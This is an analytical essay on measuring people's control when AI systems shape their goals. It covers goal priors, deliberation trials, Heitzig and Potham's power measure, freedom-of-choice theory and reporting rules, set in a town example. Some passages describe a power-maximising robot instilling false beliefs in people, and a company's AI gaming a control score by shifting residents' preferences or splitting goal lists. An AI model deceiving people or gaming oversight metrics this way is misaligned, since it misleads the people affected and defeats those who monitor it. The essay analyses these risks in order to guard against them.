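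A trial from October 2026 tested an AI system that only asks questions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans discuss a public policy by text in groups of three. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot told to stay neutral and help them examine their views, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot groups scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, by 0.31 standard deviations over the video groups and 0.27 over the writing groups.

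| Preparation | Changed their rating during preparation | Average change by the end, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 |
| Writing | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Video | 17.4% | 0.79 |

The chatbot made people reconsider earlier, but by the end of the discussion the groups had changed about equally and in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it didn't systematically steer participants. That seems right for this chatbot, but its designers had told it to be neutral, and a company with a bonus at stake might instruct its chatbot differently. An analyst who asked about goals right after the preparation might also get different weights from the three groups. Writing alone wouldn't be a neutral standard, because it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

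### Checking an exercise that AI helps to run

AI systems could do almost every job in the town's deliberation, including writing the briefing, moderating the groups, choosing which questions reach the experts and summarising what people said. They will also have influenced the residents for years before the deliberation starts. A biased briefing would hide the loss if it moved just 100 residents in 1,000 from the civic goals to entertainment.

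The easiest precaution is to randomise the order of the arguments, so that half the groups hear the case for civic goals first and the other half hear the case for entertainment first. Averaging the results from the two halves cancels any advantage from going first, and a large difference between them would mean that residents hadn't reached a settled view. But randomising the order doesn't correct for arguments that the briefing omits or puts badly.

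To find out whether AI affects the result, the analyst needs to compare groups that use it with groups that don't. She could independently assign each of three tasks (writing the briefing, moderating and summarising) to humans in half the groups and to an AI system in the other half. This makes eight kinds of group, but each comparison still uses everybody, so 800 participants would provide 400 on each side. If participants' answers were independent, that would be just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a briefing that raises the weight on entertainment from 0.4 to 0.5. But discussion makes their answers depend on one another, so she would need more people.

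One trial has already tested moderation this way. Stanford's online platform, on which more than 30,000 people have deliberated since 2018, runs small groups without a human moderator. Its software manages the queue of speakers and privately prompts quiet participants to speak, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has discussed little. Gelauff and colleagues cite a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to this platform, a human-moderated video call, or a human-moderated meeting in person. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. This is reassuring about automated moderation, but it doesn't show how a different briefing would have affected opinions.

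Keeping AI out of the "without AI" arm may be hard if the human writers consult chatbots, and researchers running the exercise online also have to exclude AI-generated respondents. Even if no AI gets in, the comparison shows only that the AI in the other arm made a difference. Human moderators have biases too, so the analyst can't assume that the groups they moderated gave the right weights.

Another option is to have rival AI systems, such as models from three companies, each write a briefing. If the reported weights vary a lot between briefings, the result depends on which model wrote the briefing. If they agree, the models may have learned the same bias from similar training text. Overlaps like this are easy to miss. In Li and colleagues' trial, the model that talked to participants beforehand also scored the quality of their discussions, and it could have favoured a style of argument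 that it had encouraged. The team compared its scores with a second model's and had people check 108 messages, but both models came from Google. Writers with opposed interests are probably a better safeguard than rival models. The entertainment company and a residents' association could each write a case and answer the other's.

The remaining check is for influence from before the exercise. The analyst recruits heavy and light users of the entertainment system, lets both groups reflect, and looks at whether their goals converge. Ideally, use of the system would have been randomly assigned, since people who chose it may always have cared more about films. If the groups still differ afterwards, reflection hasn't removed the earlier influence, but convergence doesn't prove that it has.

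Suppose heavy users start with a weight of 0.7 on entertainment and light users with 0.3, and that the exercise moves both groups nine-tenths of the way towards some common point c. If w is a group's weight at the start, its weight afterwards is

0.1 × w + 0.9 × c.

The table compares two exercises. In the first, c is 0.4 because that is what informed residents want. In the second, the briefing favours the company and c is 0.8. The score assumes the groups are the same size.

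| | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users' weight on entertainment | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Light users' weight on entertainment | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Control score | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04 in both cases, although control has fallen in one and appears to have risen in the other. Convergence shows that the exercise strongly affected both groups, but we can't infer anything about c from it. The same caution applies to the Habermas Machine, which mediated every group in a virtual citizens' assembly. The separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues, but this alone couldn't rule out a push from the machine, since they all had the same mediator. Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the machine and concluded that it didn't account for the shifts, which is better evidence against such a push than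 the agreement between groups.

Convergence between groups is better evidence of sound reflection when they share fewer materials. Suppose groups that reflect soundly converge 80% of the time. If all the groups read the same biased briefing, they will also converge about 80% of the time, so convergence shouldn't change the analyst's confidence that the reflection was sound. If each group has its own briefing, and any biases are unrelated, biased groups might converge only 20% of the time. Convergence is then four times as likely under sound reflection, and an analyst who began with even odds should now be 80% confident in it. These figures are invented, but they show why independent materials are more useful than extra participants. Materials that predate the AI systems would help, as would briefings from a town that never had them.

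Everyone will share some influences however carefully she divides the groups, including the language in which they discuss their lives and AI's effects on the wider culture. She can still test whether the entertainment system shifts residents back toward their earlier goals after the exercise. At the end of the weekend, she would randomly choose half the participants to go without it for six months, then ask everyone about their goals again. If the half who went back to it returned to a weight of 0.7 and the others stayed near 0.4, the reflective weights would have lasted only in the group without the system.

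## Weights that use no data about what people want

Surveys, holdouts and weekends of deliberation all start from something people said or did, so an AI system that influenced those people earlier may also have influenced the weights. An uninformed prior avoids this by asking nobody. The analyst lists the possible goals and, in the usual version, gives each the same weight. In the town each goal gets a third, and the control score falls from 0.60 before the handover to

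(0.3 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.50

after it. The company gains nothing by persuading residents to want films. If all 1,000 of them lost interest in the council the score would still be 0.50, whereas the complaints office would raise it to 0.57.

### Reasons for ignoring actual goals

Heitzig and Potham leave people's actual goals out of their measure partly because those goals change and are difficult to identify, and partly because they want an AI system to need as little understanding as possible of what things mean to people. A system built around human values would have to understand those values, and one built around basic capabilities would need a list like Nussbaum's, which is difficult to compile. Their measure relies mostly on structure: which states the world can be in, what people can do in each, and what is likely to follow. In the 2025 version, they add that they want the system to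 accept correction. The system therefore assumes that anyone's goal could change at any moment, and it averages over goals drawn at random from the list of possible goals. They hypothesize that a system that knows so little about people's goals could be useful as well as safe.

Two of their axioms concern the list of goals. Neutrality requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals have each level of attainment, not on which goals those are. Coverage requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list. This ensures that the sum inside the logarithm in the formula for power is at least 1, so power is at least 0. Without coverage, a person could be in a state from which no goal was attainable, and the logarithm would be undefined.

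The town's list fails the coverage test because residents can be in a state where they have none of the three things. After the handover, the sum of squared attainments is 0.99, so the residents' power is slightly negative. But the analyst could make the list pass by adding one catch-all goal that every state fulfils, such as "live some kind of life". Heitzig and Potham call coverage a very weak requirement, and it doesn't guarantee that a list includes any civic goals.

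Another of their axioms, which is more protective, requires that adding a goal nobody can reach leave power unchanged. A sum satisfies this axiom, but an average doesn't. If the analyst added "live to 200" to the town's list, the equal-weight score after the handover would drop from 0.50 to 0.375, but the sum of squares would stay at 0.99.

Heitzig and Potham tried their measure in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of square cells. It contained a robot and one simulated person, who wanted to reach a cell behind a locked door that she couldn't open. The robot did not know which cell she wanted and counted every open cell among her possible goals. It first learned how she would behave when heading for each cell. With that model fixed, it then learned by trial and error to increase her long-term power. In all five training runs, with different random seeds, it fetched the key, unlocked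 the door and moved out of her way, although nobody had rewarded it for any of those steps.

We can't learn much about weights from this result. Unlocking the door made some cells easier to reach and none harder, so the robot would have been right to do it under any weights that gave the cells behind the door more than zero. Cases like the town are more difficult, because some goals become easier and others harder. The robot also couldn't change what the person wanted, so the experiment didn't test whether ignoring her goals protects them. Finally, a grid of identical squares has an obvious list of goals, but few other places do.

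### Splitting one goal into several

The town's entertainment system provides films, games and conversation, which an analyst could reasonably list as separate goals instead of one. The table assumes that each part of a goal is attained to the same degree as the whole.

| List of goals | Equal-weight score before | Equal-weight score after | Sum of squares before | Sum of squares after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
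| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| B split in two | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| B split in three | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| A and C merged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| A and C each split in two | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.80 | 1.17 |

The town is the same in every row, but splitting B in two hides the loss, and splitting it in three turns the loss into a gain. Merging the two civic goals into "have a say in public decisions" also hides the loss. With squared attainments, splitting B in two is enough to make control appear to rise.

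If a list has k entertainment goals and m civic ones, equal weights give entertainment a total weight of k / (k + m). In the last row, that weight is one-fifth, the same as entertainment's share in the survey from before the handover, so the score is again 0.42. An analyst who weights every goal on a list equally therefore still sets the weights for A, B and C by choosing which goals to list, but doesn't have to defend those weights.

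The list of goals can also affect attainment. Heitzig and Potham calculate what one person can attain by averaging over all the goals that other people might have, so the company can't raise the score by talking residents out of making requests, although it could with frozen weights. But suppose again that the council can grant 60 requests a month, and that everyone with goal A makes one. With three equally likely goals, about 333 of 1,000 residents would make a request and 18% would succeed. If the analyst splits B, an entertainment goal, in two, only 250 would make a request and 24% would succeed, which would make the council look more responsive.

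This is an old difficulty in probability theory. Under the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to consider one more likely than another. The answer then depends on how we describe the possibilities. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Three methods of choosing the chord give different answers, although each treats all its possibilities alike. If we choose the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

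The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that symmetry can settle Bertrand's problem. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them, and only 1/2 meets that condition. His argument helps with the gridworld, where one cell is much like another, but not with the town. "Have good entertainment at home" and "change the rules AI services follow" aren't interchangeable, so symmetry can't determine how many goals each contains.

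Some decisions don't depend on the list. Heitzig and Potham consider how a robot should divide money between two people in a world with many independent features, where a unit of money controls one feature. A goal specifies how some number of the features should be. An equal division is best whether the robot weights all goals equally, favours vague goals or strongly favours specific ones. But the two people have the same list, so changing the weights can't favour one person over the other. In the town, new weights favour one goal over another, which decides whether the score rises or falls.

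### Making every state a goal

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an independent list of goals invites misspecification and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They suggest removing the list. The AI system already has a model of the world with a set of states, and each state can simply count as one goal. Power then also becomes easier to calculate, since the analyst can work backwards from the end states:

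X(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ p(s′)^ζ × X(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Here log₂ X is the person's power in bits, and p(s′) is the probability that she gets to s′ next if she wants to go there. The 1 stands for the state she is already in.

The remedy handles the splitting problem better than one might expect. A state describes everything at once, so a goal is now a full combination, such as one film, one council decision and one rule for AI services. Suppose there are 1,000 films, ten possible decisions and ten possible rules, and that the three are independent. The attainment of a combination is then the product of the attainments of its parts, which is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 before the handover and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081 after it. With ζ at 2, and counting only final outcomes, power falls by 2.83 bits. The fall would be the same with ten films or a million in the model, as long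 as the number was the same at both dates.

The company can still raise the score by adding films. Every doubling of the library adds 1 bit, so a library about seven times as large would make up for the whole loss, provided residents could still get the film they wanted nine times in ten. Heitzig and Potham's allowance for human error would limit the gain if residents had to search the library themselves, but a good recommender would remove that limit.

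The splitting problem also arises with whole areas of life. In the calculation above, A and C each lose 2 bits and B gains 1.17. If the model represents an evening at home as four separate matters (a film, a game, some music and a conversation), and each improves from 0.6 to 0.9, entertainment gains 4.68 bits and total power rises by 0.68. If the model leaves out the rules for AI services, the loss there is not counted.

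Power falls when the model includes more details that residents can't control. Suppose it rains on half of all evenings and the model starts to record the weather. Every goal then has a wet and a dry version, each with half the attainment of the original, and power falls by 1 bit although nobody's life has changed. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals because such goals were too specific for complex environments and wouldn't behave well when someone refined the world model. The 2026 appendix contains no answer to that objection.

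The formula can also give power to someone who has no choices, which is easiest to see without discounting. For example, a resident might have no choice at any point while her request passes through seven automated stages to a certain refusal. The refusal has an X of 1, the stage before it has an X of 2, and so on back to the start, where X is 8 and her power is 3 bits. A resident who can choose freely among seven final outcomes also has an X of 1 + 7 = 8. The two tie because the formula counts every state as a goal, including the stages the first resident is certain to pass through. The 2025 paper's preferred kind of list avoids this because each possible course of events satisfies exactly one goal, so the resident with no choices has 0 bits. But someone then has to decide how finely to divide the courses of events, which is the original problem.

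### Counting options on a menu

Economists had a similar argument about how to compare the freedom that different menus offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

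Each condition seems harmless, but together they allow only a ranking by the number of options. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same ranking when each option is one goal and a person is certain to get whatever she picks.

Pattanaik and Xu considered this rule naive and took their theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, describes their example, in which a person who can only travel by train has as much freedom as one who can only travel in a blue car. If both are then also offered a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free. Yet a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours. Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping that axiom because it ignores how different the options are.

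Amartya Sen disagreed about where the fault lay. He replied to Pattanaik and Xu in the same journal with *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, and van Hees reports that he blamed the neglect of preferences. On this view, the freedom a menu offers depends at least partly on what the person would want from it. Suppose the council lets residents choose from 20 colours for their rubbish bins but no longer lets them choose between two budgets for the schools. Counting options would show a large increase in freedom, but most residents would call it a loss because they care about schools and not about bins.

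Sen's objection applies directly to neutrality, but acting on it would bring back the data that the uninformed prior was meant to avoid. To say that the school budget matters more than the bins, the analyst needs to know what residents value, which AI systems may have influenced. In the extreme case, the analyst would rank each menu by its best option alone. A resident who had come to love films above everything would then count as losing nothing if the council stopped listening to her. In *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Foster also discusses rankings that combine the number of options with preferences over them.

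Van Hees argues that preferences can be kept out of a measure of freedom because they affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it she has. That distinction may work for a philosopher analysing the concept, but it is less useful to a council that pays a bonus for the score, because a company could earn the bonus with bins.

Van Hees shows that measuring how different the options are can easily go wrong, though it may seem a safer repair because an analyst can compare a train with a car without asking what anyone wants. One example uses holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. It measures how much a new option differs from a menu by comparing it with the closest option already there. It also assumes that when the same option is added to two equally good menus, the menu from which it differs more gains more freedom.

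The menus {1} and {4} offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding it to both makes {1, 3} better than {3, 4}. Adding two weeks to both doesn't reverse this, because two weeks is one week from the nearest option on either menu, so {1, 2, 3} is better than {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same holidays in the opposite order produces a contradiction. Two weeks is further from four than from one, so {2, 4} is better than {1, 2}, and adding three weeks to both makes {2, 3, 4} better than {1, 2, 3}. Measuring from the most distant option on the menu leads to a similar contradiction. Van Hees mentions other theories of diversity that avoid these results, but an analyst can't merge similar goals and assume that the outcome will be consistent.

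### How AI influence returns through the list

Heitzig and Potham expect designers to derive the list from large language models, which have learned a general picture of human goals from their training data. Nobody would then need data about any individual's goals, and the AI system couldn't act on a mistaken idea of what one particular person wants. But the training data is text written by people and, increasingly, by AI systems, so the list is itself a record of what people say they want.

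Suppose the analyst uses a model to list ten things that residents of a town might want. If the model was trained on text from before the handover, the list has two kinds of entertainment and eight civic aims. If it was trained a few years later, on posts by residents who talk mostly about films and on summaries by the company's systems, the list has seven kinds of entertainment and three civic aims. With equal weights, the control score after the handover is 0.42 on the older list and 0.72 on the newer one. These scores match those from the two surveys, although the analyst never asked a resident anything.

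The analyst could keep using the older model, but the result would be a baseline prior, with the usual drawbacks. Asking the model to list every goal it can generate wouldn't help much either. A model trained on more text about films can divide them more finely, so she would need a way to merge near-duplicates.

Replacing the list with states only moves the choice into the world model. If the company supplies the model, its systems may record every film a resident watches but reduce her dealings with the council to "contacted" or "not contacted". This needn't be intentional, because a firm that sells films has detailed records of them. Even a neutral engineer will tend to distinguish the states that people seem to care about, which is a judgement about what they want. Heitzig and Potham warn that training a world model, setting its level of detail and choosing the possible goals could all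 produce convenient but inaccurate results, which they call "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

### How it returns through what people can do

Attainment depends on how people would act if they pursued a goal, and AI systems can change this behaviour without changing the goal. In Heitzig and Potham's behaviour model, a person acts out of habit with probability ν. Otherwise she chooses deliberately but imperfectly: the better an action serves her goal, the more likely she is to pick it.

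Suppose there are four ways to approach the council and only one works. When a resident thinks about it, she is nine times as likely to choose the right way as any given wrong one, so she gets it right 75% of the time. When she acts out of habit, she stays at home and watches something. If habit governs 20% of her behaviour, her attainment is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If a few years with the entertainment system raise habit's share to 60%, her attainment is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The attainment of goal A has halved, just as it did in the town, although the council has changed nothing.

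It seems right to count this as a loss of control, but it is hard to measure. If the analyst keeps using the old figure for habit, she will put A and C at 0.6 and report an equal-weight score of 0.70, when the true score is 0.50. If she updates the figure by watching what residents do, she has to decide whether someone who stays at home is following a habit or wants to see a film. That requires knowing what the person wants, which the method was supposed to do without. If she mistakes a change of goals for habit, the score will fall even though anyone who tried to influence the council would succeed as often as before.

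A field test could avoid this. The analyst would pick residents at random, assign each a goal from the list, pay them to pursue it, and record how many succeed. She wouldn't need to know what they already wanted. Payment might make them try harder than usual, and some goals take years, but the test looks feasible for requests to a council. It would also reveal any loss of skill, for example if residents had forgotten how to make a case without a chatbot.

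An AI system that maximises Heitzig and Potham's measure has some reason to improve people's skills. In their model, a person may choose better in some states than in others, so the system gains by bringing her into the states where she chooses better. It can also raise attainment by doing everything for her. If an AI agent wins 90% of her requests to the council and she would win 20% of them alone, her attainment is 0.9, with no deduction for her dependence on the agent. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might stop working at any time. If the agent were unavailable a tenth of the time, her attainment would be 0.83, a small penalty for having lost the ability to manage without it.

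The system may also gain by misleading people. Heitzig and Potham construct an example in which two people each have one goal and can either insist on it or give way. If both insist, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both give way, each succeeds with probability 3/4. Someone who expects the other to insist does better by giving way. A robot that maximises their power will therefore make each of them believe that the other will insist. Both then give way because of this false belief, and each succeeds with probability 3/4.

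Heitzig and Potham think the better outcome might justify the deception, but they also propose penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and how the system expects them to behave. Without such a penalty, equal weights remove the system's reward for changing what people want but not its reward for changing what they believe.

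## Reporting control over a range of priors

Every prior discussed so far has a weakness. AI systems can influence it, or it goes out of date, or it depends on how someone divided up the list of goals. An analyst who doesn't trust any single prior can calculate the control score under several and report the conclusions that hold under all of them.

In the town, measured control depends only on the weight on entertainment (B), because the two civic goals (A and C) now have the same attainment, 0.3. Measured control has fallen from its starting value of 0.60 if the weight on B is below 0.5, and risen if it is above 0.5.

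| Prior | Weight on B | Score after the handover | Change from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.12 |
| Reflective | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Comparison | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.18 |

The break-even weight of 0.5 depends only on what happened to attainment:

break-even weight = average loss / (average loss + average gain),

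where the loss refers to the goals that became harder and the gain to those that became easier. In the town this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3). If the attainment of B had risen only from 0.6 to 0.7, the break-even weight would have been 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and all five priors would have shown a fall.

### A committee of priors

Philosophers and statisticians use sets of probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify a single figure. This is usually called imprecise probability, which the *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces largely to Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The entry compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one complete probability distribution. The committee's lowest and highest figures give a range. For the five priors in the table, the score ranges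 from 0.42 to 0.72.

One of the entry's examples is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so could the probability of drawing yellow, but the probability of drawing blue or yellow is exactly 2/3. Similarly, the town's analyst can know the score exactly if she knows the total weight on A and C, even if she has no idea how much residents care about one compared with the other.

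A range doesn't show which score goes with which prior, so it can mislead an analyst who is comparing two dates. If a budget cut lowers the attainment of every goal by 0.1, the range moves from 0.42–0.72 to 0.32–0.62. The score has fallen by 0.10 under every prior, but because the two ranges overlap, someone who saw only the ranges might think that control could have risen. The analyst should therefore compare the dates one prior at a time.

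When the direction of a change depends on the prior, the finding is "no verdict", which is different from "no change". The entry quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan on the difference between being indifferent, which means having judged two things equally good, and being undecided. Slightly improving one of the two makes an indifferent person prefer it, but may leave an undecided person undecided. The complaints office, which raises the attainment of A and C to 0.4, is a slight improvement by every prior. If the original finding had been "no change", the office would have turned it into a rise. But the range with the office is 0.50 to 0.75, and whether residents have more control than before the handover still depends on the prior.

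### Freedom under many possible preferences

Amartya Sen has long defended partial orderings, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he explores ranking income distributions only where several measures of inequality agree. Foster describes a similar ranking of menus. One menu offers more freedom than another only if it does at least as well on both the number of options and the quality of its best option, and better on one of them. He expects the gaps in this ranking to be tolerable because number and quality usually move together. The attainments of the town's goals moved in opposite directions, so gaps are a bigger problem there.

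Foster also developed a way to rank menus for people who might have any of several preferences, in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (1993). A menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. This can rank menus even when the preferences are opposites. Suppose a resident will want either company or quiet tonight. If they want company, they will prefer a concert to a café and a café to a library. If they want quiet, they will rank them in reverse. A menu with the concert and the library is better than one with only the café in either mood, but a menu with only the concert can't be ranked against one with only the café.

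Kenneth Arrow's approach would fill such gaps. He treated freedom as flexibility, which is valuable because people don't know what they will want later. He still mildly supported this interpretation in *Freedom and Social Choice* (Arrow, 2006). If each possible preference has a probability, the value of a menu is the expected value of the option the person will eventually like best. The control score has the same form, with goals in place of preferences and attainment in place of value. The probabilities make every pair of menus comparable, but they are a goal prior, so an AI system that influences what people will want later also influences the probabilities.

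Most of this theory assumes that people get whatever they pick. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher, 2015) extends it to menus of lotteries, which better represent a world where one person's chance of success depends on what others do.

Another option is to restrict the set to reasonable preferences, an idea Peter Jones and Robert Sugden advocated early on in *Evaluating choice* (1982). Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, illustrates its appeal with a man who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and he comes to prefer farming. Under a ranking that counts only the options he now likes best, he is as free as before. A ranking based on reasonable preferences still counts the loss, because a reasonable person could want to be a doctor.

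Costella objects that nobody agrees on what makes a preference reasonable. One suggested test is whether enough people in society hold it. Suppose the town's analyst counts a goal as reasonable if at least 20% of residents want it most. All three goals qualify in the first survey. In the second, A and C drop out with 15% each, so only entertainment remains and the score is 0.9. The restriction was meant to protect the measure from changes in what people want, but here it makes the measure more vulnerable to them.

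Constanze Binder would avoid this by ranking one option above another for a person only if none of that person's deeper values favours the other. Costella replies that people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and that observers would find this even harder to learn. Her own proposal keeps people's actual preferences but uses them to judge whether an option allows someone to express herself, including by turning it down. A resident who stays at home to watch films expresses much more about herself if she could have influenced the council than if the council ignores everyone.

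### How much the agreement is worth

Four of the five priors in the table show a fall in control, but this doesn't make a fall 80% likely, because the priors aren't independent. The baseline and comparison priors both start from the first survey. If that survey understated interest in entertainment by 30 points, the baseline would show no change and the comparison prior would show a rise.

Anyone can also sway a count of priors by adding more that favor their side. An analyst who expects a fall in control could include old surveys from ten different years, while the company could include priors based on clicks, purchases and conversation logs, all of which record the same current habits. A prior that gives every goal on the list equal weight can favor either side, depending on how finely the list divides entertainment.

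How far each prior is from the break-even weight is more informative than how many priors fall on each side of it. A briefing that moved 100 participants in 1,000 could account for the reflective prior's entire distance, but the baseline prior would have to be wrong by three times as much to account for its own. The only prior that shows a rise is also the one most exposed to the entertainment system, which is a reason to suspect it. However, some residents may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the other priors could be missing those changes.

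The table shows that residents found it harder to influence services and AI rules, and easier to find entertainment. Overall control therefore fell unless entertainment deserves more than half the weight, which can't be determined from the table.

### When every set of preferences has a veto

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues makes agreement a condition on what an AI system may do. A policy, which is the system's rule for choosing actions, is "unambiguously desirable" if

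EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Here π is the policy, π_noop is the policy of never doing anything, and EU_θ is the expected total rating of everything that happens, judged throughout by the preferences θ. Preferences are reachable if the person would come to hold them under some policy. Doing nothing always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues also require the system to choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy is at least as good under every set of preferences and better under at least one.

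Under this test, leaving Bob alone for ten steps scores 100 by his original preferences. A single exposure to conspiracy theories would reduce this to −10, so exposing him fails the test, even though he would welcome the exposure if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the system could also recommend a cookery programme, which scores 12 under Bob's original preferences and −90 under the conspiracy theorist's. Being left alone scores 10 and −100, so cookery is better under both, and over ten steps the system should recommend it every time. But the test offers less protection over longer periods because it adds up ratings. Under the original preferences, each cookery recommendation gains 2 points and each exposure loses 110, so 55 recommendations would offset one exposure.

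In most realistic cases, the rule is too cautious. If every action is objectionable under even one reachable set of preferences, only inaction is left, which is why the rule forbids the exercise trainer. A system with more influence over people can reach more sets of preferences, and its actions must be acceptable under all of them, even if it never uses that influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

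The equivalent rule for a measure of control would be to report a change only if it had the same direction under every prior that the AI systems could bring about. If the company could move the weight on entertainment anywhere between 0 and 1, the analyst could report a fall only when no goal had become easier, and a rise only when none had become harder. The analyst could report neither for the handover. This is a smaller loss than when an AI system does nothing, because an inactive system provides no help, while the analyst can still publish the attainments.

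The council still has to decide whether to pay the company's bonus when the priors disagree and there is no verdict. If it pays unless all the priors show a fall, the company can earn the bonus just by pushing the current weight on entertainment above 0.5. If it pays only when all of them show a rise, changing today's weights can't earn the bonus while the baseline shows a fall. This stricter rule will sometimes deny payment for a real improvement, because an old baseline can count a welcome change as a loss. That seems the better mistake to risk with a bonus, but if the council is using the measure as an alarm, it should investigate when any of the priors shows a substantial fall.

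### Learning and unlearning goals

The changing prior that Heitzig and Potham suggest would have adjustable rates of learning and unlearning. Different rates would place an AI system somewhere between a system that only preserves people's options and an assistant that serves the goals it believes they have. In a simple version for the town, the analyst updates the prior every year:

new prior = (1 − λ − μ) × old prior + λ × latest survey + μ × equal weights.

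The learning rate λ (lambda) pulls the prior towards what residents report, and the unlearning rate μ (mu) pulls it back towards ignorance.

Suppose she starts with equal weights after the handover, with λ at 0.2 and μ at 0.1, and every survey gives entertainment a weight of 0.7. The score starts at 0.50, passes 0.60 in the fourth year and settles at about 0.65. The services and residents have not changed since the handover, but the measure has gone from showing a loss to showing a gain because the surveys have updated its weights.

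Slow learning does protect the score from short campaigns. If publicity raised the survey's weight on entertainment from 0.2 to 0.7 for just one year, the score would rise by 0.06 instead of 0.30, and the effect would then fade. This would help against chatbots whose influence disappears within months, but it does little against an entertainment system that residents use for ten years.

If the surveys stay the same, the prior eventually becomes a fixed mixture in which equal weights have a share of μ / (λ + μ). Call this share α (alpha). The score is then

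M = α × 0.50 + (1 − α) × 0.72 = 0.72 − 0.22α,

which is 0.60 when α is about 0.55. At that share the handover appears to have changed nothing. The same result follows if unlearning is 1.2 times as fast as learning.

No fact about the town makes 0.55 the right share. The company could argue for an even split, which gives 0.61, while a residents' association could argue for a share of 0.6, which gives 0.59. Both shares sound moderate, but they lead to opposite answers. Mixing the current prior with the baseline instead of with equal weights would move the break-even share to 0.4. Someone who can adjust the rates later has even more influence over the result, because she can speed up learning after a convenient survey and slow it down after an inconvenient one.

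Fixing the share in advance removes some of these opportunities. But if the council fixed α at 0.6, the company could still return the score to 0.60 by persuading another 50 residents in 1,000 to choose entertainment. Once α exceeds 0.75, persuasion alone can't hide the loss, and the company would have more to gain from changing the list of goals. If it got the analyst to split entertainment into two goals, equal weights would give a score of 0.60, and no mixture of equal weights with the current prior would show a fall.

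According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi thought that someone who suspends judgement between two probability distributions should also consider every weighted average of the two. This is a good reason to report the control score under each prior separately instead of under one mixture. If the score falls under every prior, it also falls under every mixture of them. If it falls under some priors and rises under others, there is always a mixture under which it doesn't change, and publishing only that result would conceal the disagreement.

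### What to publish

The analyst should first report the attainment for each goal. A resident who cares only about how the town runs its services can then see that her chance of influencing them dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, whatever her neighbours want. Few people would read a list of hundreds of goals, so the analyst should also publish the break-even weight and the score under each prior.

She should commit to the priors before she knows the attainments by publishing the list of goals, the survey dates, the rules for adding new goals and any mixing share or learning rates. She should also state what will happen if the priors disagree. If she later revises any of this, she can report the old and new versions side by side so that readers can see how much of a change in the score comes from the revision.

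The gap between the current and baseline scores deserves particular attention. It is

Σ (P_current − P_baseline) × V_now,

which comes to 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30 in the town. With surveys of 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.02, and ten years of average drift in attitudes might add another 0.02. The council could reasonably start an investigation at 0.05. Investigators would first check for AI-written answers, then use holdouts and the tests of openness and endorsement to find out whether the AI systems had changed residents' goals and whether those changes should count against control.

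A large gap is a reason to investigate, but the cause may have nothing to do with AI. In the same-sex marriage example, the gap was 0.39, larger than the town's, and it arose mostly before chatbots existed.

A real shift in goals can also leave the gap at zero. This would have happened if the company had changed residents' goals before the handover, while every attainment was still 0.6. The analyst should therefore also publish the change in the weights, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. In the town this is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.50, so half the total weight has moved. A large shift with a small gap is worth investigating early, because later cuts to services that serve the abandoned goals will barely lower the current score.
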